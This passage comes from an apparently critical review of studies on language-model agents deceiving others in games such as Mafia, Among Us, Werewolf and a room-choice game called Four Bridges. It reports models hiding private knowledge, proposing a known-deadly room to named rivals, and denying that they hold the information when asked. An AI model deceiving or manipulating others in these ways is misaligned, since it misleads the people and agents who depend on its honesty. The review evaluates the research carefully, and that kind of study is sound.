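The evidence for that is weak. The percentages combine guesses made after each day of play, so the same game can count up to four times. Even if all the guesses were independent, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.4. After day four the order reverses, with 78% for GPT-4o and 63% for humans, although only nine and eight games, respectively, lasted that long.

The transcripts also differ in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words, about 18 times the human average of six, and there were nearly four times as many of them. The detector therefore had to search roughly 70 times as much text for clues. Kao and colleagues reply that length can't have been the problem, because the detector generally did better with more days of transcript. But each extra day also brings new votes and eliminations, which could easily outweigh any harm from the extra words. Also, if GPT-4o's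 innocent players sound much like its mafia players, the mafia can blend in without being good at lying.

### What the deceivers say

Kao and colleagues counted everything a mafia player said as a lie. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) distinguished between types of deception. They had agents using Meta's Llama 3.2 play 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and try to avoid suspicion at meetings. They then used Google's Gemini to sort deceptive statements into falsification (saying something untrue), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation (misleading by being vague).

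Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocation, 2.2% as falsification and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. None of the three types was significantly linked to winning. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages models from stating falsehoods but leaves them free to be evasive.

I'd be careful with the 91.2%, one might say, because vague talk is not always deceptive.

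A crewmate who was near the scene but didn't see what happened will also sound noncommittal. Milkowski and Weninger's breakdown by role suggests that Gemini labelled crewmates' statements too. The 2.2% could be too low, because if Gemini was given only the words and not the game log, it would miss many false alibis. "I was in Medbay" reads the same whether or not it is true. Human coders checked the labels on only 50 statements.

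Equivocation was also more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more ejections probably have more meetings, and so more talk of every kind, including equivocation.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, are more cautious about what such labels mean. They analysed 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 models, comparing 1,394 statements by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They left out special roles such as the seer, who inspects other players and has results to report. Wolves used more words expressing certainty, more expressing uncertainty, and fewer aggressive words than villagers did. They also seemed more emotional, but almost all of that difference came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Five LLM judges, shown single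 statements, correctly identified the speaker's side 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results don't show that the wolves were lying. Wolves know who their teammates are and have a different goal, so they would probably talk differently even when telling the truth. Cui and colleagues also did not check which statements were true, although wolves can make true statements and villagers can be mistaken. In a side test, a simple classifier distinguished the wolf side from villagers with 88.1% accuracy, and villagers from special roles on their own side with 89.8% accuracy. A detector trained on such games may therefore learn to recognise roles instead of lies.

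### Capability or obedience

One way to interpret a model's success in a deceptive role is as evidence of a capability that could do harm outside the game. A model that can keep up a false identity and hold back its sabotage until the other players trust it could do something similar for a fraudster, or for itself if training had given it a goal that its users don't share. Telling the model to deceive is a good way to measure this capability, because the aim is to find out how well it can deceive.

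The other interpretation, often called the role-play objection, is that these games measure obedience. A model that lies as Morgana is doing what the user asked in a game where everyone expects lies, and it would be a poor player if it refused. Someone who bluffs at poker may be honest with their accountant, and a model's bluffs in a game are no better evidence that it is dishonest elsewhere. Cui and colleagues likewise ask readers to distinguish between deception in a game role, behaviour under assigned objectives and lying in the real world.

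The objection is convincing about a model's propensity to deceive, but it doesn't address its capability. A model that lies only when told to would still be useful to a fraudster. The two interpretations imply different behavior when an agent has an ordinary task and could do it better by misleading someone, which is why it matters whether the camouflage in Lan and colleagues' games was spontaneous. To test what an agent would do in that situation, researchers need to give it a reason to deceive without giving it the role of a deceiver.

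### Games without a deceptive role

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues had 20 agents built on GPT-5 mini run competing economies that depended on a shared biosphere. Agents could build up industry or arms, attack a neighbour and announce whom they would attack in the next turn. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did. They classified 44% as dishonest when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% when it gave permission to lie.

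However, Bhandary and colleagues counted every mismatch as a lie, including changes of plan. An agent might announce an attack in good faith and then find that its target has rearmed. The clearest kind of deception, promising peace and then attacking, made up only 0.4% to 2% of announcements. Most of the other mismatches were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target. The researchers don't print their prompts or mention a rule against lying, so the agents may also have treated false announcements as a legitimate move.

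The rise from 44% to 65% is better evidence of deliberate lying than the 44% alone. Plans presumably go wrong about as often with permission to lie as without it, so failed plans probably don't explain why the share of announcements that named one target before an attack on another doubled with permission, from 17% to 34%. But the extra lies came from agents that had permission, so they are again better evidence of capability than of propensity.

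*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. In its game, four agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses one point. An agent scores two points for having a food room to itself, one for sharing it with one other agent, and none if three or more agents choose it. One agent receives a private message naming the death room. The agents then have 35 seconds to talk, and another 35 seconds in which they can both talk and vote for a room. No agent is instructed to deceive.

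The informed agent still has a reason to keep quiet. If it says nothing and the agents spread out over all four rooms, it gets two points and another agent loses one. If it warns everyone, four agents have to fit into three food rooms, so two of them must share. The group's total rises from five points to six, but the informed agent's expected score falls from 2 to 1.5, assuming each agent is equally likely to share.

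Casey and colleagues tested eight models as the informed agent, with 49 runs each, and classified 73% of all runs as deceptive. Runs labelled "mixed" contained both honest and deceptive behaviour.

| Informed model | Deceptive runs | Mixed runs | Honest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44 | 4 | 1 |
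| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 1 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 | 5 | 20 |
| Grok 4.6 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38 | 5 | 6 |

In these figures, an agent counts as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others, so it can be deceptive without saying anything. Only one run was classified under false statements and three under false offers to take the death room, although some of the other runs may also have contained false statements. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room.

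But the two strongest Claude models did more than stay silent. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 82%. In one run, Opus 5 presented a plan with one agent per room as a way to avoid sharing, and assigned a named player to the room it knew was deadly. Most people would call that deceptive even if every sentence in the message was true.

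The prompt also makes concealment look more acceptable than it might elsewhere. It sets the goal of maximising one's score, describes the information as private and says that the others don't know the informed agent has it. Some models may have read this as a rule to keep the information secret. In the private notes that agents wrote alongside their messages, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that revealing its knowledge could be "risky/against rules". But an agent can keep the secret without sending anyone to the death room. GPT-5.6 Luna steered the others away from the room without giving a reason in 27% of its runs.

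A second version of the game makes the secrecy explanation less likely. Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, but not which one. The information was still private, but deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. The uninformed agents also believed warnings more readily. When the informed agent was honest, someone entered the death room in 88% of the original games but in only one of 229 games in this version.

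Deception stayed common in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, and outright lying increased. The number of runs classified as containing false statements rose from one to 42, including 28 by Grok. In nearly all of these runs, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Casey and colleagues suspect that pressure from the other agents forced the informed agent to either confess or lie.

If one added sentence can change a model's behaviour this much, the 73% is a poor guide to how often it would deceive in another setting. The differences between models are more informative. All eight received the same prompt, and their rates ranged from 6% to 100%, so the prompt alone can't explain the deception. Casey and colleagues also tested an openly available model, Qwen3.6-27B, which deceived in 86% of its runs. With the same task and incentives, the rate fell to zero when they shifted its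 internal activations in a direction associated with honesty at the strongest setting, and a version trained to be honest deceived in only 6% of runs.

This partly answers the role-play objection. Casey and colleagues add that a deceptive act is still deceptive when it is a rational move in a game, but they accept that a model may care less about the consequences when it thinks it is playing a game. When they told the informed agent that the death room would eliminate players permanently, only Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour much, with deceptive runs falling from 100% to 76%. The other models may be indifferent to harm, or they may have understood that nobody would really die.

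Casey and colleagues expect similar behaviour in real deployments, where agents also have goals and private information. That seems plausible for agents that negotiate or compete with one another. But the informed agent in Four Bridges has no user to report to, and the agents it misleads are its rivals. It might hide something from a rival that it would tell a user.
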